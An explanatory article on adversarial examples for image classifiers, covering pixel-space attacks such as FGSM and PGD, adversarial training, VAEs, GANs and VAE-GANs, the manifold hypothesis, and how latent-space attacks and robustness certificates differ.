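# Finding Misclassified Images by Searching Latent Spaces: VAE-GANs and Other Generative Methods

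## What are adversarial examples, and what is a latent space?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would have no trouble with it. The best-studied cases are images. For example, a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda may label it a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no viewer can see. An attacker can also make such images less directly, using a generative model, which is a network that produces images from short lists of numbers. The attacker changes the list, and the model generates the pixels from it. Each list is called a latent code, and the space of all such codes is the latent space. These attacks take most of their mathematics from the older attacks on pixels.

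### Classifiers and their errors

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, as in the MNIST dataset, has 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A classifier f takes such a list x, returns a probability for each class, such as the ten digits, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The adjustable numbers inside the network are its weights, w.

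The loss, ℒ, measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label y. A probability of 0.9 for the true digit gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over many labelled images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Both use the gradient, the list of derivatives that measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight or pixel.

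*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack as one that aims for a specific wrong output, such as the label 8 for an image of a 3. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.

### Measuring the size of a change

The pixel-space perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to the pixels. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

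A change can be small in one norm and large in the other. Adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels of a digit gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both, which is the largest possible value for L∞ but a modest one for L2. So a tight L∞ limit permits a faint change to every pixel, while an L2 limit also permits a strong change to a few pixels. Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used L∞ as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

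### Attacks on pixels

With a norm in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, write it as follows:

maximise ℒ(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The number ε is the attacker's budget. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

The quickest approximate solution takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

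x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(f(x), y))

A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and the plus sign with a minus sign, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. The panda image misclassified as a gibbon was made using FGSM with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation, using only a linear model, for why such small changes matter. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The L∞ norm of the change is ε regardless of n, but the effect on the score grows with n, which is about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions cancel on average.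 They argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, although people can still read the digits.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image for the whole length of the step, and the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead:

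1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value, and the same goes for values below 0 or above 1.
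5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℒ(f(xₜ), y)))

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 steps of size 2. They also ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar, although the perturbations were far apart. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist where gradients do not lead, so a failed PGD attack does not prove that an image is safe. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

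Papers measure attacks differently, so their results must be compared with care. Stutz and colleagues report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified test images on which the attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues report accuracy under attack. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean images and 45% of attacked ones, the attack succeeded on half of the images the classifier had labelled correctly. Its success rate is therefore 50%, not the 55% that comes from subtracting 45 from 100.

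### Training against attacks

The obvious defence is to train on the attacked images. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, is a problem with two levels:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of ℒ(f(x + δ; w), y) over all allowed δ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the adversarial images it produces. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

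The quality of the inner attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images and reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained only on FGSM images overfitted to that narrow set and showed no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD images worked better. Their best MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 45.8%, and accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. These 2017 figures hold only for the attacks in that study. The robust networks also had to be large, because small ones trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image.

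Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can observe only the classifier's outputs. One option is then to build the adversarial example on a different classifier, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. This method, called transfer, often works, but less reliably than a white-box attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy on images made by seven-step PGD using its own gradients, 64.2% on images made using an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on images made using a copy without adversarial training.

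### One small image and its code

A 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten 7 has 784 pixels. Hardly any of the possible settings of those pixels look like a digit, and random values give static. One person's 7 differs from another's in only a few ways, such as the slant, the thickness of the stroke and whether there is a crossbar. A generative model describes the picture with about that many numbers. Its decoder is a network that takes a latent code z of, say, ten numbers and returns all 784 pixel values. Slightly changing one of the ten might make the 7 lean further to the right, changing many pixels together.

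Training, rather than a person, determines what each of the ten numbers stands for, so a single number may well control a mixture of slant and thickness. Ten is a realistic length for small images, and Stutz and colleagues used it for their learned models. Some writers also call the numbers inside a classifier's own layers "latent", but those are hidden activations, and they have no decoder to turn them into a picture.

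Generative models differ in how they learn the decoder and in whether they can also map an image to its code.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, so each image corresponds to a small cloud of codes. The decoder takes a random draw from this cloud, z = μ + σ × noise, and is trained to rebuild the image from it. Because the noise is drawn independently of μ and σ, gradients can pass through the draw to the encoder, and both networks can be trained together.

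The loss has two terms. The reconstruction term is large when the rebuilt image differs from the original, usually pixel by pixel. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It compares the cloud of codes with a fixed distribution, the prior, for which Kingma and Welling used a standard normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. For one number in the code, the KL term comes to

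½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each training image a tiny region far from the others, and the decoder would never learn to decode the codes in between. With it, the clouds cluster around the origin and overlap, so a code drawn from the prior has a fair chance of decoding to a reasonable image, as does a code that has been moved a short distance.

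### The generative adversarial network

The generative adversarial network (GAN) dispenses with reconstruction. In the version that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, a generator G turns random codes into images, and a discriminator D receives both real and generated images and returns the probability that a given one is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks play a game over one quantity:

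min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise this quantity and updating the generator to lower it. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, training ends with generated images distributed exactly like the real ones and D outputting ½ for every image. In practice, this isn't guaranteed. The paper describes one failure in which the generator maps too many codes to the same image and loses the variety of the data.

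In a GAN, "adversarial" refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that "adversarial training" in the GAN literature differs from training a classifier on adversarial examples.

A GAN has no encoder, which is its main limitation for an attacker. It can generate new faces or digits, but it has no direct way to find the code for an existing photograph. To start from a particular image, the attacker has to search for a code that reproduces it or train another network to supply one.

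### The VAE-GAN

A VAE has an encoder but tends to produce blurred images, while a GAN produces sharp images but has no encoder. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues combined the two in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), using one network as both the VAE's decoder and the GAN's generator.

A VAE measures reconstruction error pixel by pixel. If a picture shifts slightly to one side, this error may be large even though a person would hardly notice the change. To avoid this, the VAE-GAN passes the original and the reconstruction through a discriminator and compares the values in one of its inner layers. The discriminator has learned to separate real images from generated ones, so it must have learned something about which differences matter that pixel error misses.

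The VAE-GAN has three losses:

- the prior loss, which is the VAE's KL term;
- the reconstruction loss, measured in the discriminator's inner layer;
- the GAN loss, by which the discriminator learns to tell real images from decoded ones and the decoder learns to pass its images off as real.

Each network learns from only some of these losses. The encoder learns from the prior and reconstruction losses. The decoder learns from the reconstruction and GAN losses, with a weight γ that balances fidelity to the original against realism. The discriminator learns from the GAN loss alone, because it could otherwise reduce the reconstruction loss to zero by producing the same internal values for every image. It trains on real images, reconstructions of real images, and images decoded from random codes.

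Larsen and colleagues trained the model on about 200,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The plain VAE blurred everything away from the centre of the face, while the VAE-GAN's samples were sharper and had more natural textures. They judged this largely by eye. They also averaged the codes of faces with eyeglasses and subtracted the average for faces without. Adding the difference to another face's code produced that face wearing glasses. Such differences also captured correlated attributes. For example, adding the one for "male" tended to add a moustache, because the two go together in the dataset.

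The VAE-GAN reproduces images less exactly than a plain VAE, and did far worse when Larsen and colleagues scored it pixel by pixel on CIFAR-10. An image that has been encoded and decoded resembles the original but isn't identical to it, so a classifier may respond differently to the two even before any attack.

Two other families of generative model matter for latent-space attacks. Normalizing flows build images from a simple distribution through a chain of reversible transformations, so every image has exactly one code. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) reviews these models. Latent diffusion models, the subject of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), produce a code by removing noise step by step in the latent space of a trained autoencoder, whose decoder then turns the code into an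 image.

### The manifold hypothesis

The usual justification for short codes is the manifold hypothesis. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) defines it as the idea that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and offers a procedure for testing it. A manifold is a smooth shape that looks flat from close up, like the surface of the Earth, which is two-dimensional but sits in three-dimensional space. If the hypothesis is true, pictures of the digit 7 would lie near a surface of perhaps ten dimensions in a space of 784.

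In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) call the manifold hypothesis a critical assumption and give several reasons to believe it. Random pixels almost never form a natural image, yet any natural image can be deformed slightly into another. Learning an arbitrary distribution in so many dimensions should take an impossible amount of data, yet generative models learn from the data available. Studies also estimate that the dimension of image datasets is orders of magnitude lower than the number of pixels.

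These estimates are rough, though the dimension does seem to be well below the pixel count. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tried eight methods on 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, for which the accepted range is 8 to 11. The estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7, and four of the eight fell within the accepted range. For photographs of a sculpted face that vary only in camera position and lighting, the dimension should be 3, but every estimate was too high, and one was 25.7.

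A more serious doubt is whether the data form one manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that each class lies on its own separate manifold, and that these manifolds differ in dimension. A 2 can turn gradually into any other 2, but on the way to an 8 it passes through shapes that are neither. They prove that a continuous decoder with a single connected latent space cannot leave such gaps empty. To test whether real datasets have gaps, they trained one small generative model per class and compared these with a single model trained on all the data, using the same amount of computation. On MNIST, the standard error score for image quality, where lower is better, was 19.1 for the single model, 13.5 for the per-class models and 23.7 for models trained on random splits of the images. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing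 pictures, showed the same pattern. On photographs of house numbers the difference was within the noise, and on CIFAR-100 splitting by class made the results worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too few images per class. The evidence for separate manifolds is therefore good for simple images and weaker for more complex ones.

*Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) points out that most real data branch and vary in dimension, which a manifold cannot do. Three lines that meet in a Y, for example, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. On this account, it is reasonable to suppose that data are low-dimensional but a mistake to call their shape a manifold. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, whatever the distances between them, fits almost perfectly onto some smooth two-dimensional surface if there is no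 limit on how sharply the surface bends or how many holes it has. Without such limits, the claim that data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold rules out almost nothing.

In the literature on adversarial examples, "data manifold" loosely means whatever low-dimensional set the real images occupy. For photographs, nobody can specify this set. An attacker has only a decoder and the images it can produce, which will leave out some real images and, if Brown and colleagues are right, include some that belong to no class.

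## How does changing a latent code differ from changing pixels?

A pixel attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and the classifier receives x + δ. A latent attack encodes the image as z = enc(x), adds a change ζ to the code, and gives the classifier dec(z + ζ). In the form that Stutz and colleagues use, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise ℒ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

where η is the latent budget. This looks almost the same as the pixel problem, and projected gradient descent works on both. The differences come from the decoder, which stands between the numbers the attacker controls and the image the classifier receives. Even at ζ = 0, the latent attack returns the reconstruction dec(enc(x)), not x itself.

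### The decoder's Jacobian

If an image has n pixel values and a code has k numbers, the decoder's Jacobian, J, is a table with n rows and k columns. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of pixel i with respect to code number j. For a 28-by-28 digit with a code of ten numbers, J is 784 by 10.

Each column has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture of how the image changes as one code number increases. If the first number controlled slant, the first column would be bright along one side of the stroke and dark along the other.

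For a small change ζ, the first-order approximation is

dec(z + ζ) ≈ dec(z) + Jζ

so, leaving reconstruction error aside, the latent attack's pixel-space perturbation is δ ≈ Jζ. This is a weighted sum of the columns. A pixel attack can set 784 values independently, while the latent attack can only mix ten pictures.

The directions these mixtures give form the tangent space of the decoder's surface at that image. The directions perpendicular to all of them form the normal space. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) uses this division to split a classifier's adversarial risk into the risk from moving along the manifold and the risk from leaving it. In the digit example, if no column of J is redundant, the tangent space has 10 dimensions and the normal space has 774.

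The attacker also needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. By the chain rule,

∂ℒ/∂zⱼ = Σᵢ (∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ)(∂ℒ/∂xᵢ), or in matrix form ∇_z ℒ = Jᵀ ∇ₓ ℒ

Each entry of the latent gradient is therefore the dot product of the pixel gradient with one column of J. Any part of the pixel gradient in the normal space has a dot product of zero with every column, so it contributes nothing to the latent gradient, however large it is.

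Even within the tangent space, the latent attack does not simply follow the pixel gradient, because the decoder also distorts it. A step of size α along the latent gradient moves the image by about αJJᵀ∇ₓℒ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. If the decoder stretches a latent direction by a factor σ, the pixel gradient's component along the corresponding image direction is multiplied by σ².

Backpropagation through the classifier and then the decoder gives the latent gradient Jᵀ∇ₓℒ without computing the decoder's Jacobian J in full. The decoder is nonlinear, so J changes from code to code, and the attack has to recompute the gradient at every step.

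### A worked example

Consider an image with three pixels and a code with two numbers, and let

dec(z₁, z₂) = (2z₁, 0.5z₂, 0)

The manifold is the plane where the third pixel is zero. The decoder is linear, so the first-order formulas are exact. The classifier is linear too, with weights w = (0.1, 0.4, 2). Its score for the current image is 1, and the label flips when the score falls to zero, so the attacker has to lower it by 1. All lengths below are L2 norms, and the example ignores the usual limits on pixel values.

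The shortest pixel change points directly against w and has length 1/‖w‖ = 1/√4.17 ≈ 0.49. It is roughly (−0.02, −0.10, −0.48). The third pixel accounts for 96% of the change's squared length, but that pixel is zero in every image a latent code can produce, so the attack succeeds almost entirely by leaving the manifold.

For the latent attack, the gradient of the score is Jᵀw = (0.2, 0.2), so the large weight on the third pixel no longer contributes. The shortest latent change that lowers the score by 1 is ζ = (−2.5, −2.5), which has length 3.54. After decoding, this change moves the image by (−5, −1.25, 0), a distance of about 5.15, which is more than ten times the length of the pixel attack's change.

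A shorter image change is possible without leaving the manifold. The weights on the first two pixels are (0.1, 0.4), with length about 0.41, so the shortest on-manifold image change has length 1/0.41, or about 2.43. That change is (−0.59, −2.35, 0), and it requires a code change of (−0.29, −4.71), whose length is 4.72. Compared with the previous example, the image change is less than half as long and the code change is a third longer.

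An attacker who minimises the latent norm will miss this solution. One unit of z₁ moves the first pixel by 2, while one unit of z₂ moves the second by 0.5. Changing the first pixel therefore takes a quarter of the latent distance needed to change the second by the same amount, even though the classifier gives the second pixel four times as much weight.

The heavy weight on the third pixel was a choice, but there is reason to expect something similar in trained classifiers. Stutz and colleagues argue that successful training makes the loss low and nearly constant on the manifold. If the loss hardly changes along the manifold, its gradient must point almost straight out of the manifold. Experiments support this, at least for the models tested. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) found that nearly all FGSM perturbations on synthetic data were within 20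 degrees of the normal space, compared with about 12 degrees in the worked example. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the on-manifold part of perturbations to natural images contributed only a tiny share of their effect.

By the same argument, if the loss were exactly constant on the manifold, Jᵀ∇ₓℒ would be zero and a latent attack would have no direction to follow. The attack has a usable gradient only where the loss still varies along the decoder's surface after training. This fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to obtain than those made by an ordinary pixel attack, which they call regular adversarial examples.

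### Why the two budgets do not convert

A pixel budget in the L2 norm allows the image to move the same distance in all n directions. Under a latent budget, how far the image can move depends on the direction. In the worked example, a disc of codes with radius η decodes to a flat ellipse that reaches 2η along the first pixel, 0.5η along the second, and zero along the third.

In general, the singular values of J are the factors by which the decoder stretches or shrinks k perpendicular directions in the latent space. The decoder turns a small ball of codes into an ellipsoid that is flat in the other n − k directions of image space. It also bends a larger ball, because it is nonlinear.

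So no single factor converts between η and ε. With η = 3.54 in the example, the attacker can move the first pixel by up to 7.07 but the second by at most 1.77. This budget allows an image change of length 7 but excludes the on-manifold change of length 2.43 that would have fooled the classifier.

A small code change ζ moves the image by a squared distance of approximately ‖Jζ‖² = ζᵀJᵀJζ, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) describes as a way to measure latent lengths as they would appear after decoding. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) says that people usually treat a VAE's latent space as Euclidean, which is usually wrong because of the decoder.

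The stretching in real generators is far more extreme than a factor of four. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) measured it in several pretrained GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN2. The paper measured image changes with LPIPS rather than pixel differences. LPIPS is a distance computed from the hidden activations of a pretrained network, and it approximates human judgements of similarity. The eigenvalues of the resulting metric, which are the squared stretch factors, spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the largest stretch factor was about 300 to 100,000 times the smallest.

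A few directions accounted for most of the visible change. In BigGAN's latent space, the strongest directions changed which way the head faced, its size and how close it appeared, while weak ones changed shading or background. When Wang and Ponce moved codes along the weakest directions, over half of the people they tested could see no change in the image.

This unevenness is easy to miss because a random direction mixes strong and weak components, so images change at a similar rate whichever random direction one tries. Testing a latent budget with random noise would therefore make the space look much more uniform than it is, but an attacker who follows gradients can still find the extreme directions.

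Measuring the decoded change also does not establish how large it looks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that a pullback metric inherits the faults of the image distance it is based on. For example, a distance computed from an ordinary classifier's features shares that classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples.

The norm of a latent change is closer to a measure of its probability than of its visible size. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, treat a latent change ζ as if it were a draw of Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood is then a constant minus a multiple of ‖ζ‖², so a limit on the L2 norm of ζ limits how improbable the change may be but doesn't directly limit how far the pixels move.

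In their experiments, a classifier trained on images with heavy added noise was much more robust to pixel changes than one trained in the ordinary way, but no more robust to latent changes. The classifiers were small and labeled face photographs by gender. Using 600 images, they estimated the smallest change that fooled each classifier and divided the change's L2 norm by the square root of the number of dimensions. In pixel space, the average was 0.0041 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0143 for the noise-trained one, about 3.5 times as much. In the latent space, the averages for reconstructed photographs were 0.0972 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0957 for the noise-trained one.

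However, latent changes of similar length altered the decoded images more when the target was the noise-trained classifier. The pattern was the same for photographs of bedrooms and churches, but on MNIST the two kinds of robustness rose together. Buzhinsky and colleagues warn that their latent search is imprecise and so overstates latent robustness, which might have affected the ranking of the classifiers.

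Some attacks combine a latent search with a pixel budget. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and penalises any pixel that ends up more than ε from its original value. It uses a penalty instead of clipping because clipping the code does not correspond in any principled way to a limit on pixel changes, and clipping the pixels and then re-encoding them would not preserve the structure of the code.

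A penalty doesn't guarantee that pixel changes stay within ε, though. With ε set at 16 on the 0–255 scale and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacked images' average quality score (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels) corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20. That figure could not have exceeded 16 if every pixel had stayed within ε. So ε limits pixel changes less strictly in this attack than in a PGD attack.

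### Three definitions of an adversarial example

A budget restricts the search, but the image must also keep its true label in an attack. The three standard definitions handle this differently. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) give the first two in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They write o(x) for the label people would give an image, and consider only images that people can label.

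- **Perturbation-based adversarial example.** An image x for which some test image x′ exists with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).
- **Unrestricted adversarial example.** Any image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x).
- **On-manifold adversarial example.** For an image x with label y, a perturbed version x̃ such that f(x̃) ≠ y but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′. Stutz and colleagues give this definition, in which p is the true distribution of the data.

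Every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one, because the unrestricted definition only removes conditions. It no longer requires a nearby test image that the classifier gets right, so an ordinary mistake on a test photograph qualifies, even with no attacker involved. It doesn't require a generator either, and searching a latent space is one way to find such images.

The on-manifold definition sets no limit on distance; the budget η applies only during the search for examples. The definition also doesn't mention the manifold explicitly, but it excludes images off the manifold if the data have zero probability there, because p(y | x̃) is then undefined.

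Perturbation-based attacks rely on x′ being close to x to preserve the true label. By definition, people must give x and x′ the same label, but the attack doesn't include a check for this. It rests on the assumption that nobody's answer changes within a distance of ε, which is safe for faint perturbations and less so as ε grows. Tsipras and colleagues argue theoretically that robustness and accuracy conflict, but Stutz and colleagues object that the perturbations in that argument can change the true label.

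A small change is less likely to preserve the true label when made on the manifold than when made to pixels, because a small step on the manifold can turn a 5 into a 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore train a separate encoder and decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, wherever the attacker moves the code. These class-specific decoders substitute for the condition on p(y | x̃), which nobody can compute for real photographs, but the substitute is only as reliable as the decoder.

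An unrestricted example has no original image to stay close to, so its correct label depends on human judgement. Song and colleagues used a generator that takes the intended class as an input, so its images are likely to belong to that class. They also had people label the images, because the generator does not always produce the intended class.

### The two attacks compared

| | Pixel-space attack | Latent-space attack |
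|---|---|---|
| Search dimension | One per pixel value: 784 for an MNIST digit, 49,152 for a 128-by-128 colour photograph | One per code number: 10 for the digits of Stutz and colleagues, 511 for the photographs of Buzhinsky and colleagues |
| Constraint | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, which bounds the image change directly | ‖ζ‖ ≤ η, sometimes with a pixel penalty after decoding |
| Typical visible change | None, or faint noise | Smooth changes in shape, thickness, pose or shading |
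| Dependence on a generator | None | Complete: the attack reaches only images the decoder can produce |
| Reconstruction error | None | Present even at ζ = 0, unless the starting image was itself generated |
| Cost of each step | A forward and backward pass through the classifier | The same, plus a forward and backward pass through the decoder |

Shaar and colleagues measured the last two rows on ImageNet photographs. Encoding and decoding an image, without any attack, introduced a root-mean-square error of about 5% of the pixel range. That alone gave an average attack success rate of 10.2% across their target classifiers. A latent attack's success rate should be compared with this baseline, since some of the images would have been misclassified without the search.

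Their attack took 38 seconds per image, compared with 0.5 to 23 seconds for the six pixel-space attacks they timed on the same hardware. Part of the extra time comes from the decoder, and part comes from averaging over four random resizings and crops at each of the 150 steps. They also acknowledge that a latent search cannot find some effective attacks, because those attacks need fine pixel detail that the decoder cannot produce.

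### What a pixel certificate covers

Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that small changes cannot alter the prediction. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the standard form. For every image x₀,

if ‖x₀ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, then the classifier predicts the same class for x₀ as for x

The certificate covers only images within ε of x, so it remains true whatever the classifier does with images further away. It also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, which is of little use if the prediction for x was wrong.

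In the worked example, one can certify the classifier at any pixel radius below 0.49. The latent attack flips the label with an image 5.15 away, so the certificate is still correct. The certificate also covers latent changes small enough to keep the decoded image within that radius. Since the decoder stretches lengths by a factor of at most 2, this includes latent changes shorter than about 0.24, but the attack's latent change has length 3.54.

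Even small visible changes tend to take a real image outside a typical pixel ball. Leaning a white 7 slightly to the right turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to nearly white, an L∞ change close to 1. The certified MNIST classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked were certified for changes up to ε = 0.1. The generated digits fooled these classifiers, but Song and colleagues note that this does not break the defences, because they never covered such images.

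To certify a classifier against changes in slant or lighting, someone first has to define the set of allowed images. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, do this with a generator g that takes an image and a latent code and returns an altered image. In place of the pixel ball {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}, they use

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

where ε now limits the code. They train the generator on pairs of images, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. The set is then precise enough for a proof, but it may leave out some of the real changes it is meant to represent. Wong and Kolter measure this as the distance from a real altered image to the nearest image in S(x).

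*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also certifies classifiers over sets defined by generative models and notes the same weakness, that the guarantee is only as good as the generator's match to real variation. Its method handles only classifiers smaller than popular architectures such as ResNet.

A latent certificate does not rule out small pixel changes that flip the label, just as a pixel certificate does not rule out latent changes that do. In the worked example, the classifier keeps its label under every latent change of length up to 3.5, but a pixel change of length 0.49, almost all of it in the third pixel, flips the label.

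## How do VAE-GANs produce misclassified images?

Stutz and colleagues (preprint 2018, CVPR 2019) built their latent attack on VAE-GANs and used it to study where misclassified images lie relative to the data manifold. The classifiers were small convolutional networks and the largest images measured 56 by 48 pixels, so the results concern simple images and early networks.

### The datasets and the models

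Three of the four datasets contain real images: Fashion-MNIST; EMNIST, which extends MNIST to 240,000 training images; and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, which the classifiers sorted into male and female. Stutz and colleagues made the fourth, FONTS, which contains the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers specify each transformation, and a differentiable program applies it to the letter. This program is a perfect decoder, so they knew the data manifold of FONTS exactly.

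For the real images they had to approximate the manifold, and they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. Larsen and colleagues had measured reconstruction error inside the discriminator. Stutz and colleagues went back to pixels and minimised the average of these losses:

- encoder: λ‖x − dec(z)‖₁ + KL
- decoder: λ‖x − dec(z)‖₁ − log dis(dec(z))
- discriminator: −log dis(x) − log(1 − dis(dec(z)))

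The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, KL is the usual VAE penalty, and dis is the discriminator's output. The weight λ sets how much faithful reconstruction counts. A value near 3 worked for most classes, but the handwritten 1s required 5.6. The discriminator received real images and their reconstructions but no images decoded from random codes, so training never directly tested codes far from those of the encoded images.

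### The search

The attack on a test image x with label y runs as follows:

1. Encode x with the encoder for class y. This gives a code z of ten numbers.
2. Draw a random starting change ζ in which no number exceeds the latent budget, η = 0.3.
3. Decode z + ζ, run the classifier on the image, and compute the gradient of its loss with respect to ζ.
4. Update ζ to raise the loss, using Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each number from a running average of past gradients. The learning rate is 0.005.
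5. Project: clip every number in ζ to between −0.3 and 0.3, and every number in z + ζ to between −2 and 2.
6. Stop if the predicted label has changed. Otherwise return to step 3, for at most 40 rounds.

The search uses five random starts. Because the budget is an L∞ limit, all ten numbers can change by 0.3 at once, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.95. The clip to [−2, 2], a range that contains about 95% of draws from a standard normal distribution, keeps codes out of the tails of the prior, where the decoder has had little training.

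Adam changes each number by roughly the learning rate per round, or about 0.2 over 40 rounds. A run that starts near ζ = 0 therefore cannot reach the edge of the budget, so the search relies largely on random starts to cover it. A longer search might find errors that this one missed.

On FONTS, the same search can use the true decoder and change the six transformation numbers. The resulting misclassified letters are shifted, sheared or rotated. With learned decoders, typical changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These changes usually altered the pixels more than regular adversarial examples did, but the images still looked close to the originals.

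Stutz and colleagues attacked 2,500 test images through the latent space and 1,000 through the pixels. With full access to the classifier, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST could reach 80% or more. When they transferred examples from a surrogate network to the target, the rates could fall to 10% or less for both latent and pixel attacks. They calculated transfer rates only over images that both networks labelled correctly.

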